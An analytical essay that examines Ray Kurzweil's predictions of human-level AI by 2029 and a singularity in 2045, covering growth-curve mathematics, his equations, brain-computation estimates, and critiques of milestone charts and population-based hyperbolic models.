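# Kurzweil's Argument for a Technological Singularity, and What a Lower Bound on the Time to Human-Level AI Can Show

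## What the singularity claim says, and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human affairs. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stands by two predictions from his earlier books, that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come around 2045. He bases both dates on the claim that technology improves at an accelerating rate because it supplies the tools for its own improvement. He argues that extending the growth curve shows roughly where it leads. Critics have doubted the historical record, the shape of the curve and the inference from fast computers to intelligent ones.

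A more modest argument uses some of the same quantities. Suppose human-level AI needs at least a certain amount of computation, and nobody can afford that much before a certain year. Then it cannot arrive before that year. The year is a lower bound, which leaves open when human-level AI will arrive and whether it ever will.

### Three meanings of one word

Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the steepest part of a long acceleration. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a period when change is so fast and deep that it alters human life irreversibly. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributes the acceleration to evolutionary processes, including technology, which speed up because each stage supplies tools for the next. In this account, superhuman machines continue a trend that began with the first living cells.

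The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essential feature of the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which it might appear: in computers, in large networks, in close partnerships between people and machines, or through biology. Once it does, "our models must be discarded". Vinge had noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable. This claim about the limits of prediction is hard to reconcile with any detailed forecast of what follows. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepts only a weak form of it, comparing the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider sees with difficulty.

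The statistician I. J. Good had described a mechanism for runaway progress much earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This argument doesn't depend on a historical trend, and it could hold even if technology had advanced at a slow, constant pace for centuries. Researchers still use Good's term, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases where AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production.

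The word "singularity" is older than these uses. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalled a conversation about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. He grouped most of the discussion under three headings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn the same division in 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the rarer meanings is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Another is literally infinite progress, which Sandberg found few people, if any, willing to defend.

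Which evidence counts depends on which of these claims is meant. Charts of past progress bear directly on accelerating change. As Sandberg notes, they probably cannot confirm or refute a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, because neither needs a large process that is already under way. Refuting Kurzweil's charts would therefore not weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

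### Four growth curves

Let X be the quantity that grows, X₀ its starting value, and X′ its rate of change. The ratio X′/X is the growth rate, which people usually quote as a percentage per year. The four curves in this debate differ in what happens to that ratio over time.

In exponential growth it stays constant:

X′ = gX, with the solution X(t) = X₀ · exp(gt).

Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is also constant. It is common and can be very slow. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two everyday examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: a bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23.

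In double exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially, at a rate h:

X′ = g · exp(ht) · X, with the solution X(t) = X₀ · exp[(g/h)(exp(ht) − 1)].

Doubling times keep shrinking but never reach zero, so X is finite at every date. Kurzweil believes computing has grown this way because cheaper computers attract more money for improving them.

Hyperbolic growth is the standard example of singular growth, the kind that reaches infinity at a finite date. Here the growth rate rises in proportion to X:

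X′ = aX², with the solution X(t) = C/(T − t), where C = 1/a and T = 1/(aX₀).

If the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The formula therefore has no finite value at T, the end of those ten years.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K, and the growth rate falls as X approaches it:

X′ = r(K − X)X, with the solution X(t) = K/[1 + (K/X₀ − 1) · exp(−rKt)].

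The curve is nearly exponential while X is far below the ceiling K. It climbs fastest at the inflection point, where X is half of K, and then flattens.

All four curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The double exponential has h = 0.1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
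|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | none |
| 30 | 7.57 | 20.1 | 194 million | none |

At year 5 the double exponential and the hyperbola are less than 5% apart, and most historical data could easily contain an error that large. By year 10 the hyperbola has gone to infinity, while the double exponential is still below 6. The logistic curve and the exponential are even closer at year 5, but the logistic curve eventually levels off while the exponential keeps growing.

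Small changes in an equation can matter as much as small errors in the data. Sandberg discusses the general form X′ = gXᵠ. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1, but for any φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite, though possibly remote, date. From the table's starting point, that date is year 10 for φ = 2 and year 100 for φ = 1.1. Some economists reject such models outright because of the infinity. Sandberg disagrees and compares the models to theories of gravity, whose equations also produce infinities. Physicists keep those theories and take the infinities to mark where they stop applying.

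In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to historical world population figures and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Several later researchers also judged the hyperbola a good description of the historical figures, but population has not fitted the curve since about 1970. Felten had written that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems right about the long-run history, and he grants that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely.

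Kurzweil does not predict an infinity either. *The Six Epochs* acknowledges that growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical to people with unenhanced brains, and the 2024 book calls "singularity" a metaphor. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite therefore does not refute his claim.

### Why an exponential has no take-off point

Popular accounts of exponential growth describe a long flat stretch followed by a sudden, steep rise. Kurzweil called the transition the "knee of the curve" and wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach it.

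An exponential curve has no knee. Moving a years along it multiplies every value by the same number, because exp(g(t + a)) = exp(ga) · exp(gt). The stretch from 2015 to 2025 therefore has the same shape as the stretch from 1995 to 2005, with bigger numbers on the vertical axis. If a quantity doubles every year and the top edge of its chart is the latest value, the line passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart ends in 1905 or 2025. Stretching the vertical scale a thousandfold and letting the line run off the top leaves the data unchanged but makes the apparent bend appear ten years earlier.

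Steve Jurvetson noted, in a comment quoted in the blog post *Singularity is near* (2005), that if you plot the curve again five years later, the knee has moved five years forward. Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium that an exponential always seems to shoot up "just about now". Kurzweil's own books fit this pattern. He first placed the world at the start of the knee, then wrote nineteen years later that it had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s.

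On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, an exponential becomes a straight line and the knee disappears. A double exponential still curves upward, but without a corner. Unlike the knee, the date T of a hyperbola and the inflection point of a logistic curve are properties of the curve itself, so no choice of scale can move them.

An exponential curve gives a meaningful date only when it is measured against a reference point outside the curve. In Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads, the pads cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover the whole surface and kill the fish. The reference point is the size of the lake, which determines the date of the disaster. It also stops the lilies' growth, though the parable doesn't mention this. For computers, Kurzweil's reference point is human intelligence.

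### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. This definition leaves open, for example, whether the machine has to match an average person or the best specialist in each field, and whether it may have a few weak spots.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 refers specifically to the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 but did not specify how to run it. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and he thinks the rules they wrote make the test much harder than other versions. He says a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since judges would recognize one that solved any mathematical problem instantly. He expects that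 by the time a machine passes, it will be far ahead of the best humans in most fields.

Passing the test therefore depends on the machine's weakest ability that a judge can find, and a definition based on average ability would probably give an earlier date. A conversation cannot easily show whether a machine could carry out a research project over several months, so a system might pass the test and still be unable to do the full range of human work. Good's ultraintelligent machine must be more capable than either standard requires. If one definition includes all of another's requirements and adds more, its date can be the same or later but never earlier. If neither definition includes the other's requirements, forecasts based on them are hard to compare, and people who agree on every fact about a system may still give dates for human-level AI that are years apart.

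### The argument in five links

*The Six Epochs* presents Kurzweil's case as a long list of principles, with dates as estimated in 2005. His case depends mainly on five claims.

1. History accelerates. The rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade.
2. Computing gets cheaper exponentially. Its price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, doubles about every year, and the doubling time is shrinking.
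3. Hardware reaches the level of the brain, in supercomputers by about 2010 and in machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.
4. Software catches up. Brain scanning yields working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.
5. Improvement runs away. Machines redesign themselves in a cycle that gets faster and faster.

Each of these can fail while others hold. Computing could keep getting cheaper even if history only appeared to accelerate because of the choice of milestones. A slowdown in computing would postpone brain-level hardware without making it impossible. Hardware as powerful as a brain might exist for decades before there is software to match. Vinge pictured a dependence in the opposite direction, in which hardware progress would level off if machine intelligence proved unattainable, because engineers would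 be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Human-level AI might also arrive on time and then improve no faster than before.

Kurzweil's conclusion could also be true even if one step in his argument fails. Clever enough software might need less computation than the brain uses. Even steady, linear progress could produce an upheaval, according to a sketch by Yudkowsky that Sandberg retells. In this sketch, machine ability starts so far below ours that few people notice it improving until it crosses the narrow range between the least and the most able humans and keeps going.

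## Kurzweil's argument, step by step

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's explanation of why technological progress speeds up and should continue to. He published it with equations in 2001, corrected the equations in 2005 and revised several of the numbers in 2024, but his two predicted dates, 2029 and 2045, have stayed the same.

### Better tools make better tools

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, describes two feedback loops. In the first, computers help people make better computers. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next design, and automated factories built the result. In the second loop, people put more resources into improving computing as it gets cheaper, so manufacturers make more chips while each chip also gets better. Kurzweil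 holds that this second loop makes the growth rate itself increase.

Kurzweil thinks the same law governs living things, where DNA gave evolution a record of earlier successes to build on. In both cases "order" increases, by which he means information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a program that picks shares. Order has no unit, which makes the general law hard to test. If the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, as he estimates, the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His evidence for that estimate comes from charts of historical milestones. Computing does have a unit, calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, and his equations cover only computing.

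### One method takes over from another

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Progress within each paradigm follows a logistic S-curve, levelling off as the method reaches its limits. As it does, investors fund research into a replacement, which usually has a small market already. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. Transistors, which were selling well in portable radios by about 1960, then replaced them. In Kurzweil's account, many S-curves placed end to end form one long exponential.

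Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would come next. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, wrote that "we can be confident" that computing would keep accelerating after that.

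Commercial pressure explains why companies look for a replacement, but it cannot ensure that a good one exists or that engineers will find it before growth slows. For that, Kurzweil relies on the record of four successful handovers and on the distance to the physical limits. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he agrees that computing has limits, just as rabbits in Australia multiplied only until they reached the limits of their habitat. But he cites a calculation by Seth Lloyd of MIT that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, compared with the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil thinks a brain needs. That leaves plenty of room for growth, though engineers might still take centuries to use it.

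### The 49 machines

To measure the trend, Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century and plotted how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would form a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the curve starts decades before the integrated circuit, Moore's law can't be the whole explanation.

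Kurzweil fitted this formula to the data, where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11].

It gives roughly one calculation a day for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and would reach about eight months in 2045. The growth is double exponential, but only mildly so, because the growth rate rises by only about 1.2% a year.

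From 2000 onward, Kurzweil also switches his projection from conventional calculation to the kind needed to simulate neural connections, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this difference was equivalent to about six years of progress.

### Where the exponentials come from

In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil tries to derive the shape of the curve. He lets V stand for computing power per unit of cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. Two assumptions connect them:

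V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, with the solution W = W₀ · exp(c₁c₂t).

If knowledge doubles, computers become twice as powerful and produce new knowledge twice as fast. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth.

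To get the second exponential, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that these grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃ · exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · exp(c₄t) · W

If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)].

This has the same form as the double exponential defined earlier, with c₄ as the rate at which the growth rate rises. The solution Kurzweil printed in the 2001 essay was wrong, because it simplifies to exp(kt²), whose growth rate increases linearly.

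So the second exponential is an input to the model, which Kurzweil supplies through N. If c₄ is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary exponential. He does have evidence that resources grew. According to the 2005 book, the semiconductor industry's revenues rose by 17% a year for half a century while its prices fell by 40 to 50% a year.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the model, however. In the equation, the growth rate of W equals c₁c₂N, so it must rise as fast as resources do. Growth of 17% a year multiplies revenue about 2,600 times in fifty years. If revenue is a fair stand-in for N, the doubling time should have shrunk from two years in 1950 to about seven hours by 2000. In Kurzweil's data it shrank only to one year, so extra money evidently produced much less extra progress than the equation requires.

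The ordinary exponential depends on a precise assumption too, that new knowledge arrives in direct proportion to W. Suppose it arrives in proportion to some power of W instead:

dW/dt = kWᵃ.

For any a below 1 the solution is

W = [W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)kt]^(1/(1−a)),

which is only polynomial growth. When a is one half, W grows as the square of time. Starting from W = 1 and k = 0.1, it reaches 36 after a century, whereas the exponential reaches about 22,000. The power could be below 1 if discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone, or if faster computers do little to speed up the experiments and factory-building that better chips also need.

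Kurzweil considers his linear assumption, V = c₁W, conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm each raise computing power by some factor, and the factors compound. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption, but it doesn't address the worry that each new discovery takes more work than the last. In the appendix, Kurzweil makes an assumption about how computing power leads to discovery but gives no argument for it.

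A middle case fits the facts fairly well. If a is below 1 but resources grow exponentially, W eventually grows as an ordinary exponential at the rate c₄/(1−a). With resources rising 17% a year and a at 0.77, price-performance doubles about once a year. A straight line on a logarithmic chart could therefore come from strong feedback with a constant budget or from weaker feedback with a growing one. If spending stopped growing, progress would continue at the same percentage rate under strong feedback but slow to polynomial growth under weaker feedback.

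| Assumption about dW/dt | Resulting growth of W |
|---|---|
| k√W | quadratic |
| k√W, with exponentially growing resources | exponential in the long run |
| kW | exponential |
| kW, with exponentially growing resources | double exponential |
| W + W ln W | double exponential |
| kW² | infinite at a finite date |

### Why he rejects a literal infinity

If dW/dt is proportional to any power of W above 1, W again becomes infinite at a finite date, and Kurzweil's own reasoning can lead to this result. He says that cheaper computing attracts more money. If N therefore grew in direct proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², whose solution is the hyperbola. His equation avoids this by letting N grow on a fixed schedule, regardless of W. His remark about multiplying innovations also leads to an infinity. If every new piece of knowledge multiplied the rate of discovery by a constant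 factor C, then dW/dt would equal Cᵂ, and starting from W = 0 the solution would become infinite at t = 1/ln C.

Kurzweil discusses these equations in the appendix but rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite, which makes infinite knowledge hard to imagine, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), he estimates the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. But a finite universe also rules out exponential or double exponential growth that continues forever. Finiteness is therefore no reason to prefer one curve over another before growth stops, and the choice has to rest on the data.

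The equation that he prefers is

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The extra term represents a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network grows as the square of its number of users. Kurzweil thinks this is too generous, because when the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to him but not twice as useful. He estimates that the value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. He then applies the same rule to knowledge instead of users.

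The equation is easy to solve exactly. Let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so u = C · exp(t) − 1, where C = 1 + ln W₀, and

W = exp(C · exp(t) − 1).

Kurzweil gives W = exp(exp(t)), which solves dW/dt = W ln W, the equation without its first term. The error makes little difference because the correct solution is also a double exponential.

This version has an advantage over the model with N because the second exponential now arises from knowledge itself. But it depends heavily on the exact form of the network effect, since replacing ln W with (ln W)² makes W infinite in finite time again. Kurzweil gives no independent evidence that knowledge behaves like a network of this kind, and he seems to have picked the term because it reproduces the double exponential he had already found in the data. If so, the equation shows that such growth is possible but adds no support for it.

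### From the brain to 2029

Kurzweil estimates how much computation a brain requires by scaling up from parts that researchers have already imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University started with the retina. The part of the retina that detects edges and motion performs about ten million detections a second. A computer needs around 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this part of the retina, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

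An estimate from software that locates sounds also comes to about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and one from a simulated patch of the cerebellum comes to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopts 10¹⁶ to be safe. He estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹, but thinks this might be needed only to copy a particular person's mind. All three lower estimates start from perception or the control of movement, and depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron.

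Kurzweil next estimates when $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The formula in the appendix gives a date around 2023, and a chart in the main text gives 2025. He brings the date forward to about 2020 by assuming that people will use specialised chips and borrow idle computers over the Internet. He then allows about ten years for the software, which he expects to come from brain research, and so arrives at the end of the 2020s.

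The price curve accounts for the hardware date, but the decade that follows rests on a separate forecast about neuroscience. Kurzweil supports that forecast by pointing out that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that models were following close behind the data. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It objects that he shows that understanding of software is growing quickly in some sense, but never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware. To get a date from the yearly doubling, we would also need to know what resolution is enough and how long it takes to turn a scan into a working theory.

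Kurzweil had chosen 2029 before he wrote the 2005 book. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave it as the year by which a machine would pass the Turing test. In a talk quoted on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he based the prediction on his price-performance data. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Darren Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, gives the 1999 threshold as a trillion operations per second. That figure is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's books, because it is ten thousand times lower than 10¹⁶ and, by his own account, supercomputers were already a hundred times past it in 2005.

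### What 2045 rests on

Kurzweil dates the singularity by comparing the capacity of each year's new computers with that of all human brains. He estimates that ten billion brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, total 10²⁶. He expects the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. One year's new machines would then equal all human brains combined. He doesn't regard this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he says, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of humanity, so he sets the date at 2045.

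The billion in this result comes from dividing a trillion dollars by a thousand dollars. AI Impacts asks why that multiple should mark the singularity, when the events of the early 2030s would presumably be disruptive already. It suggests that a billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something dramatic should have happened. The objection seems right, because the arithmetic gives no reason to choose a billion over a thousand or a million, and a different multiple would give a different year.

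The 2005 book is also slightly inconsistent. The formula in its appendix doesn't reach 10²⁶ for $1,000 until 2049 instead of 2045, though four years matter little in a forty-year forecast. For 2045 the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would make that year's new computers about 24 million times as powerful as humanity.

A bigger difficulty is that the date and the definition concern different things. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, defines the singularity as the point at which machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. The calculation for 2045 adds up hardware and has no term for how fast machines redesign themselves or how much change a person can follow. Even if every number in it is right, it doesn't show whether self-improvement will be quick or slow in that year.

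Kurzweil also argues that the date barely depends on his estimate of the computation needed to match the brain. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The delay would be about fifteen years if the requirement were a million times higher, and about twenty-one years if it were a billion times higher. These delays are short because he expects doubling times to keep shrinking.

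### The revised figures

That expectation is missing from the main figures in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil now describes price-performance since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth, and gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. In the talk on the LifeArchitect page, he says price-performance has improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is one doubling every eighteen months on average over 85 years, so by his recent numbers the pace has hardly changed.

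Without the second exponential, the 2005 calculation no longer leads to 2045. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a personal computer performed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Forty years of doubling every sixteen months would raise that to about 10¹⁸ for $1,000. A trillion dollars would then buy around ten times the capacity of all human brains, rather than the billion times he had predicted. Errors in the brain estimate would also shift the date more. At a constant sixteen months per doubling, a thousandfold error would shift it by 13 years, a millionfold error by 27 and a billionfold error by 40.

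His prediction for 2045 has also changed. He used to describe the singularity as a billionfold increase in intelligence, and Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him saying that people would achieve it by merging with their machines. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In 2005 he compared a year's output of computers with the whole of humanity, whereas he now compares an extended mind with its own biological part. The new target is easier to reach, but the multiple is just as arbitrary.

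Kurzweil still justifies the date by the price curve. In a 2024 interview published by the NZ Herald, he pointed to the rising line on his chart as the reason the singularity was only 20 years away. In September 2026, the Hungarian technology site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he stood by both 2029 and 2045. That November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he talked about exponential expansion through machines but gave no dates.

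## Whether history shows accelerating change

Kurzweil's main evidence that change has accelerated through history is a set of charts of milestones, from the first stars to the Internet. World population and economic output offer a less subjective test, because measuring them doesn't require deciding which events were important.

### The milestone charts

Each point on these charts represents an event. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. On logarithmic axes, Kurzweil's points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to a few years.

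In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) could find no source for the events on one of the charts. He traced those on another to a list of milestones published in 2002 by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Modis had drawn on the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a timeline at the American Museum of Natural History, a book by Carl Sagan and a private message from the biochemist Paul Boyer, among other sources. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and used the other 27 entries. Modis concludes from his list that change was fastest around 2000 and will slow from then on, which is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's conclusion.

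Many entries in Modis's list combine several events. The entry for 50 years before 2000 includes the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Listing these separately would have made the gaps between entries much shorter, so their length depends partly on how Modis grouped events.

A bigger problem is how people choose events in the first place. Suppose someone remembers one event for each factor of ten in age: one from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on. The gap after the first is 900 million years, the gap after the second is 90 million, and every later gap is also nine tenths of the event's age. More generally, if each event is r times as old as the next, then

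gap = (1 − 1/r) × age.

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1, whatever the true rate of change. Important events could have come at a constant rate for four billion years, and the gaps on such a list would still shrink towards zero at the date it was written. To a monk who compiled one in the year 1000, history would have seemed to accelerate towards the year 1000. Kevin Kelly makes this objection in the title of his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", to which Kurzweil replied in 2006.

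Modis's list looks very much like this. These are six of its entries:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First mammals and birds | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
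| DNA structure, transistor | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The first milestone is two billion times as old as the last, yet each of the 26 gaps between consecutive milestones is 34% to 90% of the age of the earlier milestone. On average, each milestone is about 2.3 times as old as the next.

The acceleration could still be real, since a history that sped up towards the present could produce the same line. Some of it surely is, because the 20th century produced far more new technology than the 10th. But the charts can't show how much is real and how much comes from the choice of events. To separate the two, someone would have to fix a standard for what counts as a milestone before looking at any dates, and apply it equally to the Jurassic and the 1990s.

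### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Korotayev, who studies long-run history in Moscow, analysed Modis's list by converting each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits the rate much better:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date. The R² of this fit, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.9989.

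Korotayev then did the same with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. The result was almost identical, with a constant of 1.886 and an end date of 2027. Korotayev had doubted both lists and still has many complaints about their dates and their choice of events, but the close match persuaded him that they describe a real regularity.

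That is a reasonable thing to be struck by, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. Two authors can read entirely different books and still both remember the recent past in finer detail. Korotayev's equation is in fact another way of writing the remembering rule. If n is the number of milestones so far, and A and C are constants, adding up the rate over time gives

n = A − C · ln(2029 − t).

So n rises by the same amount whenever the time left before 2029 shrinks tenfold. A list with a fixed number of events per tenfold change in age follows the same pattern, but its end date is the date the list was made.

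The high R² doesn't show which of these explanations is right. When the ages span nine powers of ten, individual gaps can be off by a factor of two without hurting the fit much. Measuring the ages from 2000, the date of Modis's list, gives an R² of 0.9986, almost as high as the 0.9989 Korotayev gets by measuring from 2029. Only the last few milestones can distinguish the two dates, because 29 years make no visible difference to the age of an event a million years ago.

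Other calculations confirm that the end date is unreliable. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004 instead of 2027. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated two dates, 1921 and 2025. Sergey Grinchenko's calculation in 2001 gave 1981. All of these dates except Adams's second fall within thirty years of the list or calculation that produced them, roughly as the selection explanation predicts.

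Korotayev takes the 2029 date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows in the long run, rather than of an enormous speed-up in technology. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago. His main reason is world population, which was also following a hyperbola towards 2027 until it left the curve in the early 1970s. He also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, about the same factor by which the gaps between milestones shrank. But any list whose gaps shrink by a constant factor would show this match if it ended near the same date as the population curve, so the population record is better evidence on its own.

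### Population and output

A rounded version of von Foerster's 1960 formula is

N = 215,000/(2027 − t),

where N is world population in millions. Korotayev finds that it fits estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. For 1970 it gives 3.8 billion people, close to the actual 3.7 billion. For 2015 it gives 18 billion, when there were really about 7.4 billion. Von Foerster's "doomsday", 13 November 2026, has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

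In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why population had grown this way for so long. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it. For most of history, better technology also meant more food and therefore more people. If A is the level of technology and c and k are constants, a simple version of the argument is

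N = cA

A′/A = kN,

which together give N′ = kN², the equation for hyperbolic growth. Kremer traced the pattern back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age, and found that those with larger early populations had developed more advanced technology by about 1500.

This is much better support for accelerating history than the milestone charts, because it combines a measurable quantity with a plausible mechanism. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but they weren't chosen for being memorable. The mechanism also explains why the acceleration would stop, since the first equation fails once richer families choose to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. If the number of inventors stopped growing, the second equation would give technology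 a constant growth rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration could resume only if something other than population growth supplied the extra inventors.

In 2020, David Roodman applied a similar idea to economic output. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and its central projection reached infinity around the middle of this century. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, give reasons to expect a later date. The model ignores the tendency of fast or slow growth to persist, so one commenter thinks the last 40 years of relative stagnation should delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years. The same commenter adds that population growth may have driven the past acceleration, in which case the acceleration won't simply continue. Both points seem right, and the second is more serious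 because it challenges the projection itself as well as its date.

### Nordhaus's tests

Kurzweil expected faster technical progress to raise economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his 2001 argument that the economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5% a year. The American economy has grown by only about 2% a year since then.

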